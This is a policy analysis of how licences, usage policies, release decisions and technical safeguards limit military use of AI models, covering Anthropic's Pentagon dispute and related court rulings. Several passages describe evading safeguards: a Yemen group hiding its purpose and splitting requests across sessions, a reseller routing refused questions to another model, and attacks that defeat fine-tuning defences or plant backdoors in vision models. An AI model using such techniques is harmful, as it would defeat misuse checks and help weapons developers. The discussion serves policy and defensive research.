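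Ultralytics' terms send most disputes to arbitration in San Francisco, and disputes over the enterprise licence to a state court in Delaware. Even if Ukraine published proof that a Russian weapon ran one of the company's models, the Russian manufacturer could ignore both. It already builds weapons for a country under sanctions, so a copyright judgment from California would do it little further harm.

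An American military user would be easier to find and serve with papers, but a developer that won a copyright case against it couldn't make it stop using the model. Under a federal statute, a copyright holder whose work the US government infringes can only claim money, in the Court of Federal Claims. The same rule covers contractors who infringe copyright for the government with its consent.

Any damages may also be small. Bitmanagement, a German software company, proved that the US Navy had copied its 3D graphics program onto hundreds of thousands of computers without a proper licence. It asked for more than $100 million but received about $154,000, because the court based the award on what the two sides would have agreed as a fair price. Ultralytics could cite its enterprise fee as evidence of a fair price. Ai2 would find it harder to establish one, because it gives OlmoEarth away and never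 wanted to sell it for the use in question.

It's also uncertain whether breaking a ban on military use would infringe copyright. In a 2010 case about software for the game World of Warcraft, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term concerns something copyright protects, such as copying or changing the work. Breaking any other term is a breach of contract, which usually has weaker remedies. A ban on using a detector to aim a missile looks more like a term of this other kind. The developer could reply that fine-tuning changes the model and that installing it on a drone copies it. That argument depends on copyright protecting the weights, which is unsettled because a training program produces them automatically.

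People harmed by the weapon have even less recourse under the Ultralytics terms, which give no rights to anyone outside the agreement except the company's staff and contractors in a dispute. If a drone mistook a family's car for an army vehicle, the family couldn't sue anyone for breaking the Responsible Use Policy and would have to rely on other law.

No developer is publicly known to have sued an army or a weapons maker for breaking a ban on military use. Neo4j could enforce its licence because the defendants were in the United States and openly advertised what they had done, but a developer would have neither advantage against a secret military project.

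Licences probably have more effect on companies that want to stay within the law. A defence contractor with a legal department will normally check the licences of the software it uses, and may reject a model whose licence bans military use even if nobody threatens to sue. The contractor can usually find a substitute, though this takes some time. YOLOX, a detector that the Chinese company Megvii released in 2021, does much the same job as the Ultralytics models and is free for any use under Apache 2.0.

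## Do providers' usage policies hold when a military is the customer?

A company that hosts its own model should find it easier to enforce its rules than one that has released the weights. These rules are usually in a usage policy that customers accept when they sign up. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have all had policies that ruled out some military or surveillance uses, and each has had to decide what to do when a military wanted more than its policy allowed.

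Most of these disputes concern cloud storage or language models rather than object detectors, but militaries rent detectors on similar terms. In the Google case, a general-purpose model was used to detect objects.

### Google and the drone footage

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after protests over Project Maven. It promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The weapons clause covered technology whose main purpose was to injure people, so it might or might not cover software that finds a vehicle for somebody else to attack. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

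In July 2024 someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud support staff to help make Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The request appears in internal documents attached to a former employee's complaint, according to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). The sender's name matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint describes as a military contractor. Google's staff ran internal tests and made suggestions. After several messages, the CloudEx employee said the problem had resolved itself.

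Google denies that it broke its principles. A spokesperson said that staff had given only "standard, help desk information" and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. But Google's video analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute, so $200 would buy about 39 hours of video. Gemini is priced differently, so this is only a rough guide, but 39 hours is plenty for testing a system that a military might later use on a larger scale. The principles also had no exemption for small accounts.

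The complaint links the work to Israel's operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence for this. The documents show that a customer wanted to find soldiers in aerial video and that Google's staff tried to help, but not what anyone did with the results.

This customer was easier for Google to notice than the officers who seem to have used Google Photos in Gaza without telling the company. The request came from a military email address, and the sender copied a Google employee who, the complaint alleges, worked on the Israeli military's account. A simple search of support tickets for military email addresses would have found the request.

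The former employee filed the complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American companies tell investors. Outsiders have no right to enforce a usage policy, but Google had repeated its principles in federal filings, and the former employee alleges that it misled investors by breaking them. The SEC declined to comment, and a complaint doesn't automatically lead to an investigation.

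### From a pledge to "any lawful government purpose"

In February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. It said it needed to help democratically elected governments compete in AI. That December the Pentagon announced that Gemini would be the first model on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform for staff.

In April 2026 Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow classified work. A company spokesperson said the deal included API access to Gemini, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract permits "any lawful government purpose" and reportedly gives Google no veto over how the military uses the model, according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company still believed that AI should not be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate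 human oversight. If the reports about the veto are right, the contract gives Google no power to enforce that view.

The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that more than 560 employees had asked the chief executive to refuse such a deal, in an open letter published hours before the news broke. A larger protest in 2018 had ended Google's part in Maven, but this time the leadership "dug in its heels", according to Fortune (2026). Competition probably explains some of the change. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to supply models for classified work, so Google would have lost the business by refusing, without keeping AI off classified networks.

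Google's internal ethics review still has some effect. According to Tom's Hardware, the company withdrew in February 2026, after an ethics review, from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Google can enforce a refusal to build something much more easily than a limit on how a customer uses it, because it decides what its own engineers work on.

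### OpenAI and the voice-controlled gun

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company rewrote it without those words. The Intercept reported the change two days later. The new version still barred users from developing or using weapons. OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency.

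In December 2024 OpenAI expanded its defence work through a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. OpenAI stressed that this was defensive, but a system that shoots down a drone is a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the ban on weapons had evidently come to depend on who was using them and why.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", automated decision-making and military intelligence. According to a companion article's headline, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI "designed to rarely say no". That would matter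 because a model trained to refuse certain requests can keep refusing them even where its maker can't monitor its use, whereas a usage policy depends on the customer to follow it.

OpenAI treated a private weapons project differently. In January 2025, videos spread online of a motorised rifle that a hobbyist had connected to OpenAI's voice service. The hobbyist spoke an order, the model turned it into commands for the motors, and the gun swung round and fired. OpenAI cut off the hobbyist's access for breaking its policy, and said it had identified the violation before journalists asked about it.

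This is a clear case of a provider enforcing a weapons rule under ideal conditions. The developer used OpenAI's ordinary commercial service, had no contract exempting him from the rule, and published the evidence himself. The company lost almost nothing by cutting him off. OpenAI would have had more trouble finding a drone maker who kept quiet, and much more trouble refusing the Pentagon.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

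Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. As in the Google case, outsiders learned of this from leaked documents and people with inside knowledge, the sources for a Guardian investigation in August 2025.

Microsoft disabled some of the services that September, which is more than most providers have done. It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. It had already fired employees who protested against its work for Israel and asked for a tougher response.

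The cut-off may have come too late to affect the surveillance much. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre in early August, within days of the first article, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If so, the data was gone weeks before Microsoft disabled the services in late September.

After the October 2023 attacks, a Google employee warned colleagues that Israel's defence ministry might turn to Amazon if Google didn't approve its requests for more AI capacity, The Washington Post reported. The Israeli military reportedly uploaded photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024, which suggests that it was already using more than one American cloud. That makes it easier to leave any one of them.

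### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerns Claude, which is a large language model, not a perception model, but ran alongside vision models in Maven Smart System (MSS). According to CSIS, an anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The figures are round and come from an unnamed source, but they suggest why the Pentagon wanted to keep such a model.

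Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024. Its usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always forbade the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

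These limits didn't obviously forbid what MSS does. Officials say a person decides on every strike. If so, using a language model to summarise intelligence for that person isn't autonomous warfare. MSS is also used mostly to monitor foreign battlefields. A commander could have used Claude to help plan hundreds of strikes in a day without breaking either limit.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept.

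He warned that the Pentagon would otherwise declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally given to suppliers that might let an enemy tamper with military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the requested access.

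The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The war with Iran began a day later, and CSIS cites reports that US forces used Claude through MSS in that war, even though military leadership had just called the product a security risk.

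MSS no longer uses Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models months before, and that about 90% of classified use had moved overall (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said MSS users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael was not a neutral judge, but nobody has reported that MSS stopped working without Claude.

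Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Its refusal prevented the Pentagon from using new versions of Claude under contract for the two forbidden purposes, but the Pentagon could still use another company's model for them.

### The argument over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon argues first that Congress, the courts and the president decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier that forbids something lawful puts its own judgment above theirs. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued more calmly that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department rather than to a technology company (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

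The Pentagon also has a practical concern that terms such as "mass surveillance" have unclear boundaries, and officers can't stop during an operation to argue about them with a company's lawyers. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. That would work poorly if missiles were already in the air. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology that a mission depends on.

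Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". A manufacturer can set limits on the use of its product without claiming command of military operations. Anthropic had also tested the model and knew its failures better than most buyers could.

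Amodei's argument about surveillance was different. He held that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records about people, for instance, and a model could combine them into profiles that no team of analysts would have had time to produce. On this view, "lawful" is a weak limit because legislators haven't considered what the technology can do. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) supports part of this, reporting that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI.

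The reliability argument is easier to settle, at least in principle, because the two sides could agree on tests and loosen the limit if the models passed. Tests can't settle the surveillance argument, since a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective. That argument depends on who should decide when the law is out of date. The Pentagon is right that a private company has no democratic mandate to decide this. But the company was declining to sell one product for two purposes, not making a rule for the whole country, and Hegseth himself said the department had many other suppliers.

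Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The lawsuits that followed are therefore mainly about whether the government can go beyond ending the contract and penalize the company by labeling it a security risk.

### Two labels and two rulings

Hegseth applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), one label rests on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the other on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to a label under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

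In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 label in March 2026 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo, which warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Neither side disputed in court that Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government dropped most of its argument about interference and relied instead on a lack of trust in the company.

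Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them. The officials' own behaviour supported her conclusion. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". The department had also given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

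The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other label. In April it refused to suspend the label during a war, and on 25 September it upheld the label by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, explains that the 2018 law is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

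The majority also answered the point that Anthropic can't alter a deployed model. It reasoned that the Pentagon will want new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes through training, and that a department that refused all updates would be left with AI "trapped in amber". This describes the technology fairly. The same reasoning would probably extend to companies that supply perception models, because an object detector also needs retraining when the enemy changes its camouflage.

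It is less clear that the risk justified the label. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it for use. If they found that a new version refused legitimate work, they could keep using the old one while they looked for a replacement. Tests can miss problems, especially rare ones, but that is true of every supplier's model. The Pentagon now uses several suppliers, which protects against the same danger without labeling any of them a threat.

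Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only deceptive or subversive conduct, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on how the government uses a product (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's demands and possibly being labeled a supply chain risk.

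The two rulings don't conflict on what the laws mean, because the laws' definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. They disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was retaliating against a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Both motives were probably present. The contract dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but not why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

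A federal court ruling allows the Pentagon, for now, to keep Claude out of its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but they show that a rehearing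 is a realistic possibility.

The cost to Anthropic is disputed. The company told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But Amodei had said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told staff that Claude was second in the App Store, according to passages of the April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A company with a large consumer business can afford to refuse the Pentagon more easily than Clarifai could.

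### Kept, rewritten, waived or breached

The outcomes fall into four groups, and some rules belong in more than one.

| Rule | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | Staff helped with a request about military drone footage in 2024, and the company removed the pledge in 2025 | Allegedly breached, then rewritten |
| Google's position on human oversight | The 2026 contract allows any lawful government purpose | Waived by contract |
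| OpenAI's ban on military use | The company deleted it in January 2024 | Rewritten |
| OpenAI's ban on weapons | The company cut off the hobbyist with the gun but helps to build anti-drone systems | Kept for a private user, read narrowly for defence work |
| Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Journalists exposed the use, and the company disabled some services | Breached unseen, then partly enforced |
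| Most of Anthropic's restrictions | The company loosened or offered to drop them for the Pentagon | Waived by contract |
| Anthropic's two remaining limits | The company refused to drop them | Kept, and the customer left |

A provider that rewrites or waives its own usage policy breaks no law, and there can be good reasons to do it, such as allowing work on air defence. But these policies can change quickly, which matters to an engineer or investor who relied on one. OpenAI changed its policy without advance notice, and Google dropped a promise it had made to calm its own staff.

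The table probably understates the last kind of failure, breaches that nobody saw. The known breaches came to light because someone leaked documents or talked to a reporter. Microsoft's own review missed the surveillance, and no public account suggests that Google's reviewers objected to the drone footage. Two arrangements common among military customers keep a provider from learning much about breaches.

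### What a provider can't see

In the first arrangement, the model runs on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet. The provider hands over a copy of the model, and users' requests never leave the government's systems, so the provider can't monitor them as it normally could if it hosted the model.

According to the court record, the version of Claude for national security users includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the requests or the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was a "purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce. In practice, a model hosted this way is much closer to downloaded weights than to a commercial cloud service, although the provider can still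 withhold the next version.

There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a request might reveal to a software company's support staff where an attack will take place. An independent inspector with a security clearance could check whether the military was keeping to the contract and report back without revealing the operation. None of the four companies is publicly known to have such an arrangement.

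In the second arrangement, the military buys through a reseller. Soldiers using MSS work in Palantir's software, which sends their questions to whichever language model is installed. Anthropic's customer was Palantir, whose customer was the Pentagon. Each contract can pass on the rules of the one before, but the model's developer doesn't see who is using the model or for what mission. It has to rely on the reseller to report a breach by the reseller's own best customer. CloudEx may have been a similar intermediary between Google and the Israeli military, although in that case the email address revealed that the user was the military.

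A provider in this position can still ask how the military uses its model, but the question may count against it. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the raid on Maduro. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the question as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working when soldiers needed it, and the D.C. Circuit included the episode in its account of the department's reasons. Other providers therefore have good reason to hesitate before asking.

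## Can release decisions or technical safeguards slow the flow?

Licences and usage policies set rules for what people may do with a model they already have. A developer can also limit who gets the model, or try to train it so that it can't learn certain tasks. Neither approach does much to slow the spread of small object detectors, which anyone can already download. Limits on access can probably still delay the spread of large general-purpose models, though by months rather than years.

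### What each release option can still prevent

| Option | What the developer can still do | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Full open weights | Take down its own page, withhold the next version | Every copy that people have already made |
| Gated download, where users apply for the weights | Turn applicants away, keep a list of who has a copy | False applications, copies that approved users pass on |
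| Hosted access | Check requests, close accounts, change or withdraw the model | Users who hide their purpose, and anything they build and take away |
| No release | Keep the model on its own computers | Theft, and rivals who build something similar |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show why a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted language model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are downloaded from the website Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could release a better version, but nobody would have to switch.

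Detectors are even harder to recall because their files are so small. The smallest Ultralytics models are under 10 megabytes and fit in an email. A developer can release open weights with a filter for harmful requests, but the filter is separate software that anyone running the model can leave out.

Limiting downloads to approved users fails if even one of them shares a copy. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week.

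Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages. The developer hosts the model first, watches for unexpected uses, and then decides whether to publish the weights. This is a sensible way to find unforeseen problems, but it is less likely to expose a weapons maker, who can wait for the weights without using the hosted model.

### The substitution test

Withholding a model matters only if the people it is meant to stop can't get something nearly as good for free. Suppose a new detector finds 73 of every 100 military vehicles and the best free one finds 70. If the new one is withheld, a drone maker using the free one finds 3 fewer vehicles in every 100, and a few hundred extra training images from the relevant front might close that gap.

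Withdrawing small detectors from release would do little to slow their military use. If Ultralytics withdrew all its models tomorrow, engineers could still use the copies they have, Joseph Redmon's original YOLO models, or YOLOX. They would lose some time and perhaps a little accuracy.

Release controls work better for labelled battlefield footage, because no free collection as large as Ukraine's is publicly known. Ukraine lets companies train on its footage but not copy it, and this restriction probably has some effect. People can still collect their own footage, however. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russia-based team that took Ukrainian combat footage from the web and trained a classifier to divide targets into "enemy" and "friendly".

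Large general-purpose models have fewer substitutes because few companies can afford to train them. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that they are also cheaper to adapt for military use than narrow models, because one model can already do many kinds of work. The $70 guidance module shows that a narrow model can be cheap to adapt too, but a narrow model does fewer kinds of work, so a vehicle detector, for example, can't also summarise intelligence reports.

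The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. A leading company that withholds its weights therefore gains roughly that much time before a comparable open-weight model appears. If Meta had never released Llama, the Russian drone developers that CSIS studied could still have used Qwen, a Chinese model.

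The lag varies widely between tasks, which an average does not show. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares several Claude models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Task | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a photo, median error | 37 km | 385 km |
| Photos placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 16.7% |
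| Locating a person's home from a week of posts, median error | 20.1 km | 26.4 km |
| Simulated drone hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 15% |
| Simulated drone hits across all nine settings | 20% | 1.6% |

In the drone test, the models wrote guidance software for a simulated quadcopter that started 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle. The software had to follow the vehicle, which was marked with a box in the first frame. Each model had 12 launches per trial and could revise its code after each launch.

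Withholding Claude would do little to protect people whose posts reveal where they live, because Kimi K3, a free model, is nearly as good at working that out. The gap between them in writing guidance software is much larger, but it may matter less in practice. The models were tested without internet access, and none of them used a trained detector or a ready-made tracker, both of which an engineer working with Kimi K3 could download. Anthropic warns against mistaking the gap for safety. It has an interest in people worrying about open models because it sells closed ones, but its own models got the more alarming scores.

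### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

If developers can't recall weights, they might instead release weights that are useless for certain purposes. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *SOPHON* with image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, and with image generators. They were worried about misuses such as guessing people's sexual orientation from photographs, not about weapons, but the method could in principle apply to both.

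SOPHON copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on forbidden images as an attacker would, and measures how well the copy has learned. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will learn less. Rounds of ordinary training in between preserve the permitted skill. In simplified form, training tries to minimise:

μ × error on the permitted task − error on the forbidden task after simulated fine-tuning

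The number μ sets how much the permitted task counts. For the forbidden task, reversing the standard training penalty produces larger adjustments as the model gets worse, which can make training unstable. Deng and colleagues replaced it with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. This penalty is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 but only about 0.1 when p is 0.1, so the adjustments shrink as the model forgets.

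The main test used a classifier for ten kinds of everyday object. The forbidden task was to classify images from a second set of ten classes, made up of animals and vehicles. After 20 passes through the forbidden images, an unprotected model reached about 85% accuracy, and a new network trained from scratch reached 63%. The protected model reached at most 15%, where guessing would give 10%, so an attacker would have done better to train a new network. The protected model's accuracy on the permitted task fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%.

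Hong, Xiang and Liu got a much worse result when they tested SOPHON with a different network and different images in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025). The protected model scored 24.8% on the forbidden images at first, but 72.9% after they fine-tuned all its weights on a tenth of the training set. The protection also reduced accuracy on the permitted task to 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary model.

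They also tested four other methods. A specialised attack that used only permitted images raised accuracy on forbidden images to 44–64% for all five methods. The two studies aren't directly comparable, partly because Hong and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes through the data instead of 20. But the longer test is more relevant because a real attacker chooses when to stop.

Neither study tested an object detector. Detectors would probably be harder to protect, because the permitted and forbidden tasks overlap heavily. A rocket launcher is often a lorry with launch tubes on the back, so a model that is hard to retrain to recognise one may also be hard to retrain to recognise a fire engine, which a civilian customer might want.

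Newer work mostly concerns other kinds of models. *Patronus* (2025) protects image generators and notes that earlier research on resisting fine-tuning dealt with simple classification. For language models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that researchers defeated leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two defences, TAR and SEAM, which earlier researchers had defeated by slightly varying the fine-tuning. It shows that attacks that need no fine-tuning can also defeat such protections, although TAR held up better when combined with another defence.

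*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a newer defence and explains that the protection has to be in the weights before release, because someone who controls the training can skip any safeguard that operates during or after fine-tuning. One of its test attacks retrains only the last five layers of a model, which takes few resources by the standards of a military laboratory.

Researchers have tested defences using different attacks and different measures of success, so it is hard to tell which defence is best. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by testing 21 open-weight language models against the same nine kinds of tampering. A similar benchmark for detectors would be useful, with tanks as the forbidden class and lorries as the permitted one.

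### Filtering the training data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that several teams greatly reduced language models' knowledge of biological threats this way, but another team found that its filter made no useful difference to gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better on a whole field of science or engineering than on narrow topics. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it removed many harmless documents.

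COCO has no class for tanks or missile launchers, but this has not stopped developers from adding them to detectors through fine-tuning. In the *Zhousidun* tests, 557 images were enough to teach a YOLO model to find parts of warships in similar pictures.

A user can restore the appearance of a tank to a model with just pictures of tanks, whereas restoring a missing field of biology would take a large body of technical text and some idea of what was missing.

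### Checks on hosted models

A provider that hosts its model has a chance to notice misuse. Anthropic describes six cases in which people used Claude for conventional weapons work, or for the intelligence and procurement behind it. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through, because the group hid what the software was for and divided the work between sessions. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and the group asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic then banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran without Claude.

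A Russia-based team used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The design let the drones select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which did only ordinary freelance work. Banning the accounts cut off the coding assistance, but the team could keep any code and trained classifier it had saved.

A ban had even less effect in Mali, where a consultant had used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so it continued to operate after the ban. A reseller serving life scientists got around the checks by using a competitor's model for questions that Claude would have refused.

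In these cases, monitoring caught some weapons developers, but a provider can report only the ones it finds. Anthropic has since added classifiers, which automatically check for weapons-related requests, but it expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses.

Providers of hosted detectors have less evidence of how customers will use the results. A written request often reveals something about its purpose, but a logistics company and an artillery unit could both upload aerial video and ask the detector to find trucks. The provider would have to rely on other clues, such as the customer's identity, the location or sudden requests to find trenches.

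### Should militaries and commercial AI stay apart?

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues argue that debates about weight release miss the main danger of foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that developers adapt for many jobs. Companies train these models on personal data collected from the web or bought from brokers, and no method can reliably remove it afterwards. An adversary could use the models to find and watch the people in the data. A military that adopts such a model also takes on any weakness planted during its development.

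They conclude that it may be necessary to keep both personal data and military systems away from commercial foundation models. They also want governments to require records of the data and labour behind every military model, and to study whether militaries could build their own. The evidence for the argument's three main premises varies.

The claim about personal data is only partly right. Anthropic gave models a week of posts from each of 1,697 anonymised social media users. At least one model located the homes of 135 users (8%) to within a kilometre, and 95 of those users had mentioned something like a street, a venue or a student residence. Given only a user's pseudonym, the models did no better than guesswork, so the revealing information in this test came from the posts and not from the models' memory. The test can't show what the models had memorised about people under their real names,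 because it used only pseudonyms.

In the face recognition cases, Israeli officers and American immigration agents compared faces with government or military databases, so cleaning up a model's training data would not have protected the people in those databases either. Khlaaf and colleagues' proposal to restrict the flow of personal data would help more, because it could also keep photographs out of collections such as Clearview's.

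They also call arguments about publishing weights "futile", because attackers can extract training data and parts of a model through ordinary access. "Futile" is too strong, although newer evidence supports their concern. Anthropic says that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude between May and July 2026 and used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. But the campaign needed thousands of fraudulent accounts, which a download would not have required, so withholding the weights made copying slower and more expensive.

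Their last premise is that attacks on one foundation model will carry over to others. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests this with images altered to fool a public vision model. The images still fooled lightly fine-tuned versions of the model, but were much less effective when all the weights had been fine-tuned. A military that starts from a public model can therefore partly protect itself by fine-tuning all the weights.

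Fine-tuning a vision model can also activate a flaw that an attacker has hidden in it, as *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes. In one experiment, altered aerial images made the fine-tuned model report a parking lot that wasn't there, even though the attacker and the victim had used different datasets. This is a good reason to keep records of where models come from, as Khlaaf and colleagues recommend, and to test a model again after fine-tuning it.

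Their proposal would do little about small attack drones, even if every government adopted it. YOLO isn't a foundation model as they define the term, and a tank detector needs no personal data.

### Onboard or remote

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a November 2026 paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends that leading American AI companies consider giving vetted defence firms access to coding tools with fewer restrictions and developing small models for the military to buy.

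The paper starts from a trade-off between running a model remotely and running it on the drone. The most capable models need far more computing power than a small drone can carry, so the drone has to contact them over a radio link that an enemy can jam. A smaller model can run on the drone but handles fewer situations. GovAI expects militaries to use both, with more sophisticated autonomy appearing first on remote computers and on a few large, expensive drones.

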